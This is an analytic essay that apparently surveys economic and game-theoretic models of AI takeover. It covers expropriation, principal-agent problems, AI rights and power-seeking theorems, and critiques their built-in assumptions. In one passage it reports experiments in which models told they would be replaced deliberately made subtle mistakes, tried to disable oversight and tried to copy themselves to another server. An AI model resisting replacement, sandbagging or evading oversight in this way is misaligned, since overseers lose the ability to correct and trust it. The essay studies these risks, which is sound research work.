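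By the four tests, the result is built in. It follows in one step, as it did when Bob robbed Ann without losing anything, and it may fail if killing is risky or destroys something the AI wants. In the model as written, people are never safe. The model predicts only that an AI with the power to take everything will take everything, which its author assumed. The AI is in effect the strongest person in a jungle with no limit on consumption, a case that Piccione and Rubinstein had set aside as uninteresting.

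The defence still holds, because a valid argument with a built-in conclusion can show people where they disagree. A sceptic has to attack the premises and a person who expects catastrophe has to defend them, since the theorem supports none of them. The post also goes too far in saying that AI-risk writers do not bother with models because "they all show that" an AI would gain by killing everyone. In models with the difference form of the contest function, two rivals may both stay unarmed, and Olson's stationary bandit keeps his subjects alive because he profits from their work.

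### An attack that might fail

Suppose trade gives the AI a utility of 6, a successful attack 10 and a failed attack 0. If an attack succeeds with probability *q*, it has an expected utility of 10*q*, so the AI attacks only if *q* is greater than 60 per cent. The theorem covers the special case in which *q* is 1.

The threshold depends on how much the AI values additional resources. Suppose the world contains 100 units of resources and the AI would have 36 of them through trade. If its utility is the square root of its resources, trade gives it a utility of 6 and conquest gives it 10, as in the example above, so it attacks if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If its utility equals the amount it owns, it attacks at any chance above 36 per cent. The post assumes that each extra unit of a good is worth no more to the AI than the last. This assumption is a technicality in the theorem,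 but it matters a good deal once attacks can fail.

The threshold also depends on what happens to an AI that fails. If its owners merely retrain it and it still ends up with a utility of 3, it has less to lose, so the threshold falls from 60 to about 43 per cent. An AI that expects little from peace is also more dangerous. With only 1 unit of resources instead of 36, the square-root AI would attack at any chance of success above 10 per cent. Giving an AI more resources could therefore make it more cautious, unless they also improve its odds.

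This version does much better on the failure test, but it covers only one decision. An AI that doesn't attack this year, when its chance of success is 50 per cent, may attack in three years, when its chance is 70 per cent. Its owners might foresee this and shut it down first, for the same reason that Bob attacked Ann before she grew stronger.

### Who catches the fish?

Nobody in an exchange economy produces anything, so killing the owners of the goods does not reduce the supply of goods. A commenter on the post proposed adding the other agents' productive capacity to the model, since the AI might then get a better bundle of goods by keeping people alive, or even by making them more productive.

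This can reverse the result. Suppose the AI bakes 10 loaves and people catch 10 fish. They trade 5 for 5, and the AI again gets a utility of 25. If it kills everyone, it takes their boats and sends out machines, which catch a fraction *s* of what people caught. It then has 10 loaves and 10*s* fish, for a utility of 100*s*. Killing gives it more than trade only if *s* is greater than one quarter. If the machines would catch 2 fish, the AI gets 20 and prefers to trade. If they would catch 5, it gets 50 and prefers to kill, provided its chance of success is above 50 per cent.

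The post's theorem assumes that *s* is 1, so production does not fall at all when everyone dies. An equally simple model with *s* at 0 would build in human survival. The argument should therefore be about how well machines could replace human labour, and *s* would presumably rise as the AI got better at running the machines.

The theorem of comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem compares trading with being left alone, and leaves open whether one party could gain more by killing the other and taking their property. It therefore doesn't guarantee a place for people, though economists sometimes answer that it does. In the example, the AI gains from trade at every *s* below one quarter and also at many values above it, where it kills the people anyway.

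Even if people survive, trade may not take place. If the AI could force people to fish and leave them 2 of the 10 fish, it would have 10 loaves and 8 fish, for a utility of 80. If *s* is below 0.8, it would prefer this to both trading and running the boats itself.

### What a sceptic might deny

The post considers possible objections to its premises. One is that an AI might be unable to kill everyone. The author concedes that the model doesn't address this, but worries that an AI running many copies of itself could gain a large technological lead. Economists also often expect rival AIs to keep one another in check, as people do. The author replies that AIs that all want people dead will find a way to cooperate and share the gains, particularly if there are only a few leading laboratories.

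That reply is too hasty. In Jordan's model of pillage, Carol protects Ann from Bob because she can see that she would be his next victim. Likewise, an AI that helps another AI seize the world's resources may strengthen its own future conqueror. This might give people some protection, though one person owning everything is also a stable outcome in Jordan's model. The author's other point is better. Anyone who relies on an AI's inability to kill has a reason to support safeguards that keep it unable, including limits on how powerful models can become.

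A sceptic might instead expect developers to choose safe goals. The author replies that finding such goals is the central concern of AI alignment, and doubts that it is easy. Nobody has written down a utility function that is both safe and useful, and nobody would know how to install one. Training may produce a good goal without anyone specifying it, but people do not understand the process. One commenter cited two outlines of how to create a safe utility function, but agreed that no detailed specification exists.

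The author is more hopeful about giving AI systems wants that they can satisfy without violence. The tie case understates how well this could work, because if attacking carried even a small loss, a satisfied AI would prefer peace. But the author thinks AIs with limited wants would lose out to those without such limits, in influence and in the market. The author therefore suggests requiring laboratories to show that an AI agent's goal is safe to pursue, and expects this to be a small burden if safe goals are easy to find. This does not quite follow, since a safe goal can be easy to find but hard to prove safe.

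The remaining objection is that language models do not maximise a utility function. The author agreed about the models of the time but expected laboratories to build agents, meaning systems that search through possible actions in pursuit of a goal, because agents perform better. The author was right about the incentive. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes how companies that pioneered language models have now built agents that browse the internet and carry out complex tasks with little supervision. In the post, the author had called on laboratories to commit to not creating agents until they could align them.

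But an agent that books flights doesn't necessarily want more of every good. The theorem requires an AI with a single fixed goal that it pursues regardless of the harm to others, and the ability to plan does not by itself give an AI such a goal. In Masumori and Ikegami's harshest test, most of the language models never killed, although they lost nothing by killing.

### Hired help

Economists and AI-safety writers had argued over a similar problem some years earlier. In a principal-agent problem, one person (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) who has different interests and whose actions the principal cannot fully see. Suppose Ann hires Bob to tend a crop that is worth 10 if it succeeds. If he works, which costs him 1, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If he shirks, it succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Ann sees only whether the crop succeeds, so to get Bob to work she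 has to offer him a bonus of 2.5 for success. He then earns 2 on average, which is 1 more than the work costs him. This extra 1 is called an agency rent, and Ann still keeps 6 on average.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe in which AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people want, and some systems come to seek influence. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that this would require agency failures far worse than any in the academic literature. Models in that literature usually assume perfectly rational agents, who still earn only modest rents. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help to run a kingdom, and doubted that the child would do worse with more capable helpers.

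Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined his argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They found that Christiano's scenario did not need unusual rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary ones, accumulate influence and use it against people later. For example, if Bob saves his bonuses, buys a gun and shoots Ann, her loss does not count as an agency rent. They asked several specialists but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. One reader noted that they had not described how they searched, which matters when a conclusion rests on what a search did not find.

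Carlier and Davidson then turned to a different fear, that an AI will do something catastrophic that its makers never thought of. Nearly all principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they exclude this danger. A few allow for an unaware principal, but the economists Carlier and Davidson consulted thought the conclusions followed too directly from the assumptions to be informative. In the example, suppose Bob can also sell Ann's field, which would bring him 20 and cost her 100, but Ann has never thought of this. He sells it. If the modeller leaves that action out, Bob earns a rent of 1 and Ann does well. Both outcomes depend on which actions the modeller lists, and neither helps show whether a real AI would have such an action or whether its makers would have overlooked it.

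Hanson objected in the comments that real employers often overlook things, so if models without unawareness missed much of what goes wrong, economists would have had good reason to add it. He also pointed out that many useful models have conclusions that follow directly from their assumptions, "such as supply and demand". He is right that simplicity is not a defect, but a coffee grower can use supply and demand to predict that a frost in Brazil will raise prices, and can then check the prediction. A model of unawareness would be similarly useful if it predicted when principals overlook dangerous actions, but the models that Carlier and Davidson describe assume that they do.

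In another comment, Wei Dai asked why imperfect monitoring should produce rents, since competing agents would bid them away. In the example, Bob would pay up to 1 for the job, so Ann could recover the whole rent if he had the money in advance, but the rent remains if he has none. Carlier and Davidson accepted the correction and changed their claim from saying that AI agents will earn rents to saying that they could.

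The models also assume that courts enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that institutions might not be able to detect and punish a powerful AI's abuses. Carlier and Davidson thought that people would quickly stop using AI systems they could not hold to an agreement, and a commenter replied that this assumed part of what was in dispute. Another commenter thought legal contracts were irrelevant, because people delegate to computers by programming them. Ann's problem would then be less how to reward Bob than how to determine what he wants.

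Principal-agent models remain popular for studying AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies them to scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own goals. These models fit scheming better than unforeseen accidents, because a principal who suspects scheming can plan for it. For the more extreme scenarios, Carlier and Davidson suggested studying how rulers have protected themselves from their own guards, some of whom killed their kings.

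## Do models in which AI trades with humans escape the objection?

A hopeful model can have a built-in conclusion, just as the theorem about an AI that kills everyone does. In some models, a misaligned AI spares people because it profits from their work or from contracts with them. In another, it doesn't try to conquer people because it would need a stronger AI to do so and could not control that AI.

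### A superintelligence that needs zinc

Thompson imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that wants to make paperclips and cares nothing for people. It needs zinc, which people own. He first assumes that people are strong enough to punish theft, then removes their defences one at a time.

Suppose the AI would gain 10 by buying the zinc and 100 by stealing it unpunished, but would end up with a net loss of 20 if people punished the theft. People would lose 60 if they let the theft go unpunished. If they would lose only 30 by punishing it, they will do so, and the AI will buy the zinc, but if they would lose 80, they will do nothing and the AI will steal it.

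Thompson next makes the AI too strong to punish, but gives it equally strong rivals that control other territories. People can flee to a rival, as Tiebout's residents could move to another town, so to keep them from leaving, the AI takes only part of the zinc. Fleeing helps only if the rival takes less, and Thompson assumes it does. He suggests the rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent.

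Competition could also make things worse. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2023) models firms that use AI to automate production, including the production of more AI. If the AI systems are not perfectly transparent, machines that steer production towards making more machines can displace those that serve efficient production. Consumption then falls to catastrophic levels in the only stable competitive equilibrium.

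### Taxing or stealing

Now suppose that people have nowhere to go. A single AI can trade with them, take everything at once or tax them every year, as Olson's stationary bandit does. This table follows Thompson's ranking of the AI's payoffs and adds some numbers in the last column.

| What the AI gets | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything people have, in the year it steals | *S* | 100 |
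| Tax, every year | *T* | 40 |
| What it can still take in each year after stealing | *s* | 20 |
| Gains from trade, every year | *E* | 10 |

Ann faced the same choice in her valley, with the land's income *R* in place of *s*. The AI taxes if

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

With the numbers in the table, its discount factor must be at least 60/80, or 0.75.

The fraction is less than 1 whenever *T* is greater than *s*. So once Thompson ranks the tax above what the AI gets after stealing, a patient enough AI will tax. If *s* were 45 instead of 20, no discount factor would be high enough to make the AI tax, and patience would only make stealing more attractive, as it did for Ann.

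Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. That patience protects people only if his ranking is right. He argues that people who have lost everything will produce less zinc, which is plausible, but he leaves out the zinc the AI could mine with its own machines. His ranking assumes without argument that the replacement condition holds.

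By the earlier tests, the claim that a patient AI will spare people is built in. It follows from the ranking in one step, and it fails if machines can mine the zinc cheaply enough. Even a patient AI could take everything if it had a better use for people's land, contrary to Thompson's conclusion that the worst outcome requires punishment, escape and patience all to fail.

The AI in this version never trades, because Thompson ranks trade last. People survive as taxpayers or as slaves. Thompson expects a patient owner to feed, treat and educate slaves if that raises their output.

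Thompson brings trade back in his last version, which he bases on Leeson's caravans. The AI has only one chance to take anything, so people produce just enough to live on, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. If trade is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6, it pays as long as its discount factor for the delay is at least 0.6. Here Thompson ranks trade above stealing from people who produce little, which reverses his ranking in the tax model. He explains that theft uses energy and computing power that the AI could use elsewhere, but if the earlier ranking still held, the AI would take the little that people had. The game also ends when people deliver the zinc, so the AI cannot take back its payment.

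Thompson briefly considers an AI that wants nothing from people but harms them through, say, pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that greater harm would give them more reason to raise the money. But a bribe works only if people have something that the AI wants and cannot take.

### Would people earn their keep?

Thompson supports his ranking with comparative advantage. He argues that even if the AI were better than people at mining zinc, it could use its computing power for something more valuable, such as designing tiny machines. It would therefore leave the mining to people and have a reason to keep them productive.

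In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain comparative advantage with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer is faster, but she hires the accountant because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

The example of the lawyer and the accountant assumes that the lawyer can't take the accountant's house. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, objects in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that comparative advantage does not make people's work worth more than the resources they use. He calculates that an AI that had captured the rest of the Sun's output would give up less than a billionth of its energy by leaving the Earth its sunlight. This is like asking a man with $170 billion for $77, and Yudkowsky expects the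 AI to refuse. People might not be able to buy the sunlight either, because the AI could probably produce more with it than they could. He gives the example of Native Americans, who did not keep their land by trading with Europeans: "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on."

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a later post on LessWrong, discusses another of his examples. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but they were sent to the glue factory anyway. One commenter thought that comparative advantage might still protect workers from AI with narrow skills, but not from AI that could do whole jobs for less than any human wage.

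Salib and Goldstein accept much of this. They argue that how people fare depends on which resource the AI is short of. Suppose repairing a server takes an AI one hour of computing and 2 units of energy. A person who did the repair would use no computing but would need 20 units of energy for food, heating and other needs. If an hour of computing is worth 100 to the AI and a unit of energy is worth 2, the repair uses resources worth 104 if the AI does it and 40 if a person does. If a unit of energy is worth 10, the figures are 120 and 200, and the AI does better to take the energy and let the person starve. The AI gains by supporting the person only if a unit of energy is worth less than about 5.6.

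They add that a more capable AI might gain more from trade, since its computing time would be more valuable, and that it might make energy plentiful by building fusion reactors. But it might make chips plentiful instead, and then people would be more expensive than chips.

A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes a similar point about upkeep. It argues that if AIs can replace people perfectly and cost less to run, people have a comparative advantage "only in theory", because the resources that sustain people could produce more AI labour. A reply called perfect replacement "a very big if" and said that being better at a narrowly defined job is not enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest that robots may remain worse than human hands at some delicate tasks, or that AIs trained on human writing may come to prefer that people do certain things. These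 are reasons to expect people to stay useful for longer, but none follows from the theory of comparative advantage.

### Attack or ignore

Salib and Goldstein, a lawyer and a philosopher, focus mainly on an AI of "moderate power", which could do people great harm but might lose a war with them. In their first game, people and a misaligned AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it, and the AI attacks by permanently preventing people from pursuing their goals.

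| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People ignore AI | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking whatever the other side does, so attacking is the dominant strategy for both. If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. The same is true for the AI, so both attack, although both would prefer peace. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the two farmers' single-season game.

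Salib and Goldstein blame the law for these incentives. AI systems are property, so a company can legally delete one whose goals only partly match its own and replace it with a better match. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives governments a reason to help the company. Threatening to punish the AI does not deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

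War is built into this game's payoffs as firmly as killing is built into the theorem. If a one-sided attack did enough damage to leave the attacker with 2,500 instead of 5,000, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce other games, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is a common model of conflict and the hardest of these games to escape.

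They first consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted. People would still make the AI work for them, but would have to leave it with something. The AI would obey only if it got more than the 1,000 it could expect from a war, and people would prefer this arrangement to ignoring the AI only if they kept more than 3,000. The two sides therefore need more than 4,000 between them. A one-sided attack yields 5,000 in the original game, so the right can prevent war, but if the attack yielded 3,999, no version of the right would.

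### Vaccines for computing power

Salib and Goldstein favor giving AI systems the rights that companies have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to start a war would be useless, since after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power.

In the model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 bargains, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get from an attack. Both sides therefore do better to keep trading, provided each expects the other to do the same.

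This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein think discounting would generally just mean that more bargains were needed. But with a discount factor of 0.999 per bargain, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000, so no number of bargains is enough. Peace requires a discount factor of at least 0.9994 per bargain. That is a yearly discount factor of about 0.80 with one bargain a day, which is not very demanding, and about 0.993 with one a month. The model therefore works best when trade is frequent and both sides expect it to last.

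The model also favours trade by limiting what the winner of a war gains. Trade keeps creating wealth, while a successful attacker gets 5,000 and nothing more. If the AI could use what it seized to earn another 3 in each period when it would otherwise have traded, attacking would always be better. So whether trade is the better choice depends on the replacement condition, as in Thompson's model.

A further problem is that an example in the paper's appendix works only because an attacker loses what it has already earned. Two sides can trade for three rounds, each worth 4, for a total of 12. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent ends up with 10 in total, however much it earned before. If it could keep its earlier gains, it could trade twice, attack in the third round and finish with 18. Both sides would foresee this, and by backward induction they would attack in the first round. Salib and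 Goldstein note elsewhere that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end, and this game ends after three rounds.

Even with many bargains, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. If each side thinks the other is equally likely to attack or trade, attacking brings it 3,000 on average, and trading brings it half the total value of the bargains. Trading is better only if the bargains are worth more than 6,000 in total, which takes over 2,000 of them. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights before AI systems are dangerous, to show, by giving something up, that they intend to cooperate.

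### Who are the players?

Salib and Goldstein's model treats all people as one player and all AI systems as another. They argue that treating AI systems as one actor "may not be a simplification at all", because copies of an AI with the same goals may act as one, and the first very capable AI may discourage investment in others. This does not explain why people should count as one player. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that a company gains from shutting down a misaligned AI, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else.

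An AI's payoff from attacking depends on its circumstances. Suppose that an AI can run only in one company's data centres, so that destroying the company would bring it 1,500 instead of 5,000. It would then prefer to leave the company alone as long as the company did the same. Once it had copies elsewhere, attacking might again be worth 5,000, so the same AI could be safe in its first year and dangerous in its third without any change in the law or in its goals.

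Another objection is that the opening game happens only once and leaves no room to negotiate. The two sides end up with a total of 2,000 after war and 6,000 under peace, so Fearon's bargaining range is very wide. Salib and Goldstein answer with repeated bargains, which let each side gain a little at a time without trusting the other with everything at once.

They also concede that rights could make an AI more dangerous by letting it buy weapons or more computing power. They would forbid it to improve itself without human oversight, and suggest that people prepare to destroy advanced chip factories if an AI tries to take over. That threat would change the payoffs more than a contract could, because it would reduce what a conqueror gets.

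### An AI that cannot trust its helpers

Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) builds directly on the jungle model. It ranks people by strength and adds an AI that wants to make paperclips. If the AI is stronger than everyone and can always use more resources, it takes everything. This result is built into the assumptions, and Gans writes that the proof "is trivial and is omitted". With current technology, a paperclip maker would leave most things alone because it can use only certain metals. But an AI could learn to make paperclips from other materials, which would remove the limit on consumption that protects the weak in the original jungle.

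Gans then assumes that the AI uses up resources to become stronger. Suppose that people have 1 unit of resources in total, spread evenly along the ranking, and that reaching strength *s* uses up *ks*²/2 units. Becoming slightly stronger lets the AI rob slightly more people, and it stops when the extra resources used equal the extra loot. If *k* is 2, it stops at the middle of the ranking, takes half a unit and is left with a quarter after subtracting what it used. If *k* is less than 1, it takes everything. At this stage, the model predicts a takeover only if gaining strength uses few enough resources.

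His hopeful result comes from two further assumptions. The first is that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power requires one that specialises in power. The second is that the paperclip AI cannot control such a helper any better than people can control the paperclip AI. The helper would take all the resources to gain more power, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore never creates the helper and has to get its resources through trade.

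Gans thinks that telling the helper to hand over what it seized and then stop would fail, because the helper could never be sure it had finished and would keep gathering power just in case. Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) similarly challenges the assumption that any capable AI with a goal will try to improve itself.

Gans's conclusion follows quickly from the assumption that the AI needs a helper it cannot control. He points out that it no longer follows if a single AI can gain power while keeping its original goal. He says the paper gives conditions that might offer some assurance and is not a call for complacency. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, published by VoxEU, he allows that a takeover might happen if an AI could solve the control problem "with perfect confidence", and he sees a greater danger in a person who builds an AI to seek power from the start.

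The AI would not need to be certain that a helper would obey before creating one. Suppose it can make 10 million paperclips without a helper, a billion with an obedient one, and none if the helper rebels. If it cares only about the average number of paperclips, it will create the helper whenever the chance of obedience is above 1 per cent. Gans's result therefore holds only if the AI has almost no chance of controlling the helper or strongly dislikes risk.

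### Where evidence could help

Data on costs would be the most useful evidence for judging Thompson's model. Researchers could compare the cost of supporting a person with the cost of running a machine that does the same work, including the maintenance and mining it requires. They could also track the price of energy relative to computing. Thompson's ranking would be more plausible if machines still needed a lot of human labour. Wages alone would be weaker evidence, because employers today have to pay workers and cannot simply take their land.

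Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade discourages violence. A 1999 survey of research on trade and conflict found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This supports the idea that people are less willing to fight when they have something to lose, but none of these traders could replace their partners with machines. Colonial conquest, in which settlers often wanted the land more than the labour, is a closer comparison to AI.

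Gans's result depends on whether an AI can pass its goals on to a more powerful successor. Salib and Goldstein describe experiments in which researchers told earlier AI models that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models deliberately made subtle mistakes, tried to disable their oversight or tried to copy themselves to another server. This suggests that an AI may resist a successor that does not share its goals, as Gans assumes. It also fits Salib and Goldstein's opening game, in which an AI resists replacement. A more direct test would be to let a model train its own successor and measure how often the successor kept the model's goal. Even a modest success rate would undo Gans's result.

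## Do theorems about power-seeking assume what they prove?

Thompson's AI and Gans's AI both want paperclips, and the AI in the exchange economy with a killing option wants more of every good. A sceptic can dismiss all three models by denying that a real AI would have such a goal. Two groups of researchers have tried to answer this objection by proving that the goal hardly matters. Their proofs were meant to formalise instrumental convergence, an idea that Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed from 2008 onwards. An instrumental goal is one pursued for the sake of another goal, as when a student wants money to travel. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. If so, an AI might take people's resources whatever it ultimately wanted.

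### Burning the valley

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into regions. At each step an agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions use or produce resources such as energy. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's states equally.

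In their example, each region is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it for good and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose people live in a valley with the bits 1, 1, 0, 0, and an AI has a workshop with the bits 0, 0, 0, 0. The AI's utility is the number of 1s in the workshop, and the valley's bits don't affect it. If the AI leaves the valley alone, the best it can do is burn two of the workshop's bits and turn the other two into 1s, for a utility of 2. It burns all four of the valley's bits instead, because that yields enough energy to turn the whole workshop into 1s, for a utility of 4.

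Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about when an agent draws resources from a region. If the agent is indifferent to the region and can draw resources from it without lasting loss, at least one of its best plans does so. If those resources also let it reach a better outcome elsewhere than it otherwise could, all of its best plans do so. The third theorem covers an agent that cares about the region, but by less than it stands to gain from the resources. In the example the gain is 2, so the AI still draws on the valley if the difference between the valley's best and worst states is worth less than 2 to it.

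The result depends heavily on the condition about lasting losses of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan that meets it a "cheap lunch", and compare it to building solar panels, which use up energy at first but later return it. Their formal definition is stricter than the comparison suggests, because every step has to return whatever it used. A raid that used up 1 unit of energy to bring in 4 would not qualify, although the agent would gain by making it. Nobody in the model resists, and the agent knows exactly what each action will do, so the assumptions are nearly the same as those in the first example of Bob robbing Ann.

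The theorems show only that the agent will get something out of the region, not that it will plunder it. They fit a roving bandit who takes the whole harvest, a stationary bandit who taxes half of it, and a merchant equally well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this, and expect an agent to trade for as long as trade brings in more than force. The valley burns because its people produce nothing, so the AI has no reason to keep them at work.

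Benson-Tilsen and Soares also concede that their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. They were answering writers such as the physicist Frank Tipler, who expected a powerful AI to leave people alone because the universe has plenty of resources. They reply that an AI could collect energy in space and strip the Earth of resources too, unless stripping the Earth used up more than it yielded. They think a net loss is unlikely, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day.

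The result is built in for an agent that does not care about people. If more resources help the agent and taking them has no downside, it follows directly that the agent takes them. An equally plausible assumption that taking has a downside could reverse the result. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) compares this to how he grinds up coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare. He finds the third theorem more interesting because it covers an AI that does care about people, but he objects that it gives no reason to think the AI would care too little.

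In the example, designers could make the AI count each 1 in the valley double. The AI would then burn three of its own bits, turn both of the valley's 0s into 1s and have enough energy left for one 1 in the workshop, so resources would flow into the valley. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would answer that the residents might have liked their two 0s. Thorstad is right that a designer can easily raise a weight, but this helps the residents only if the AI counts what they value, which is much harder to write down.

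Thorstad also suggests multiplying the value of each act by the probability that people would judge it not to be catastrophic. An act worth 100 with a 10 per cent chance of being judged acceptable would count as 10 and rank below a harmless act worth 50. But an act worth 10,000 with the same chance would count as 1,000 and rank above it. His other suggestion, to rule out every act below some minimum probability, avoids this problem. Both rules depend on how accurately the AI estimates what people would think.

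### Three rooms against one

Benson-Tilsen and Soares have to specify how much their agent cares about each region. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) instead counts how many goals would favour each action. It uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that learns from rewards. The model consists of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A goal is a reward function, or a list of these rewards, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible over time.

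Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one room and the right door to three, and the agent stays for good in whichever room it picks. Only the rooms carry rewards, which are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the right door is best three times in four. If the room on the left represents being switched off, avoiding shutdown is best for three quarters of goals. With 99 rooms on the right, it would be best for 99 per cent.

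The theorem does not need random draws. Four different rewards, such as 10, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. The 10 lands on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. For any four different rewards, at least as many assignments favour the right door as the left. This is because swapping the reward in the left room with the one in a room on the right, using the same room on the right each time, turns every assignment that favours the left door into one that favours the right, and no two assignments turn into the same one.

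Turner and colleagues extend this argument from rooms to whole parts of an environment. An action tends to be optimal if it leads to a part that contains a copy of the part another action leads to, and the agent can't reach either part any other way. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's scoring.

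They define the power of a state as, roughly, the best reward an agent could expect from there on, averaged over many possible goals. If the rewards in the rooms are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going left has a power of ½ and going right has a power of ¾, which is the average of the best of three draws.

With this definition, the claim that agents tend to seek power can look like a tautology. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post about an early version of the work, Turner admitted that one of the relationships he had shown was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. The later paper includes an example in which the action that leads to more power is usually not optimal. One action leads to a state with power ¾ and another to a state with power ⅔, but the second is optimal two times in three because going for more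 power would be a detour.

The definition of power also makes it harder to draw conclusions about conquest. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that if power means being able to pursue one's ends without cost, it is useful by definition, but so are birthday candles that cost nothing. He adds that power in this sense is not zero-sum, so an AI could have more of it without people having less. The example with the two doors has only one agent, so nobody loses anything to it. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower others. They conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

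### What counts as an option

The three-to-one result depends on treating the three rooms on the right as separate options. If they were so alike that they always had the same reward, the agent would be comparing only two draws, one behind each door, and each door would be best half the time.

Thorstad bases an objection on this, which he calls the Dreamland Problem. Suppose designers replace the single switched-off state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. With nine such rooms on the left and three on the right, the left door is best nine times in twelve. Either this would work on a real AI, in which case the danger is easy to remove, or the AI would treat the nine rooms as nearly equivalent, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what an AI will do.

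One answer is to count only differences that matter to the agent. This would deal with the sheep, but it requires knowing something about the agent's goal, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

The count also treats every assignment of the rewards as equally important. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some assignments may be more likely than others in practice. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this the centre of his criticism. He imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder, and gives these outcomes values of 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping her is best in only 6 of the 24 ways to assign these values to the outcomes, the same proportion as for the left door. But nobody would conclude that he has a three in four chance of committing a crime, and adding more crimes to the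 list would not make him more dangerous.

Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They write that without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power. They add that we do have other information, because designers usually try to choose a good reward function, though choosing one may be hard.

How often training fails to give an AI the intended goal matters far more than the number of rooms. Suppose training gives the AI that goal, under which it prefers to be switched off when told, 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise assigns the rewards at random. The theorem doesn't determine this 20 per cent failure rate, only how often an AI with random rewards resists, which is ¾ of the time with three rooms on the right. Overall, the AI then resists 0.2 × ¾ = 15 per cent of the time. With 999 rooms, it resists just under 20 per cent of the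 time. If training failed only 1 per cent of the time, the AI would resist less than 1 per cent of the time however many rooms there were.

The theorem's conclusion is not built in. The swapping argument is short, but the conclusion does not restate a premise, and Turner and colleagues had to work out which environments have the necessary symmetry. The theorem also passes the failure test, because its conditions are explicit. But the forecast that a real AI will probably seek power follows only if all goals are about equally likely. Assuming a moderately successful training process instead can reverse the forecast.

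### Goals drawn at random

Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects. He supposes that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what Sia would tend to do if it were rational. If Sia has only two possible actions, each is equally likely to be the better one, whatever the actions are. With more actions or a series of choices, he finds three biases in what Sia would choose.

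Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose two of its three options have certain outcomes and the third is a fair coin toss between two other outcomes. If the values of all four outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve, each certain option is best about 35 per cent of the time and the coin toss about 30 per cent. The value of the coin toss is the average of two draws, so it is less likely to be extremely high or low.

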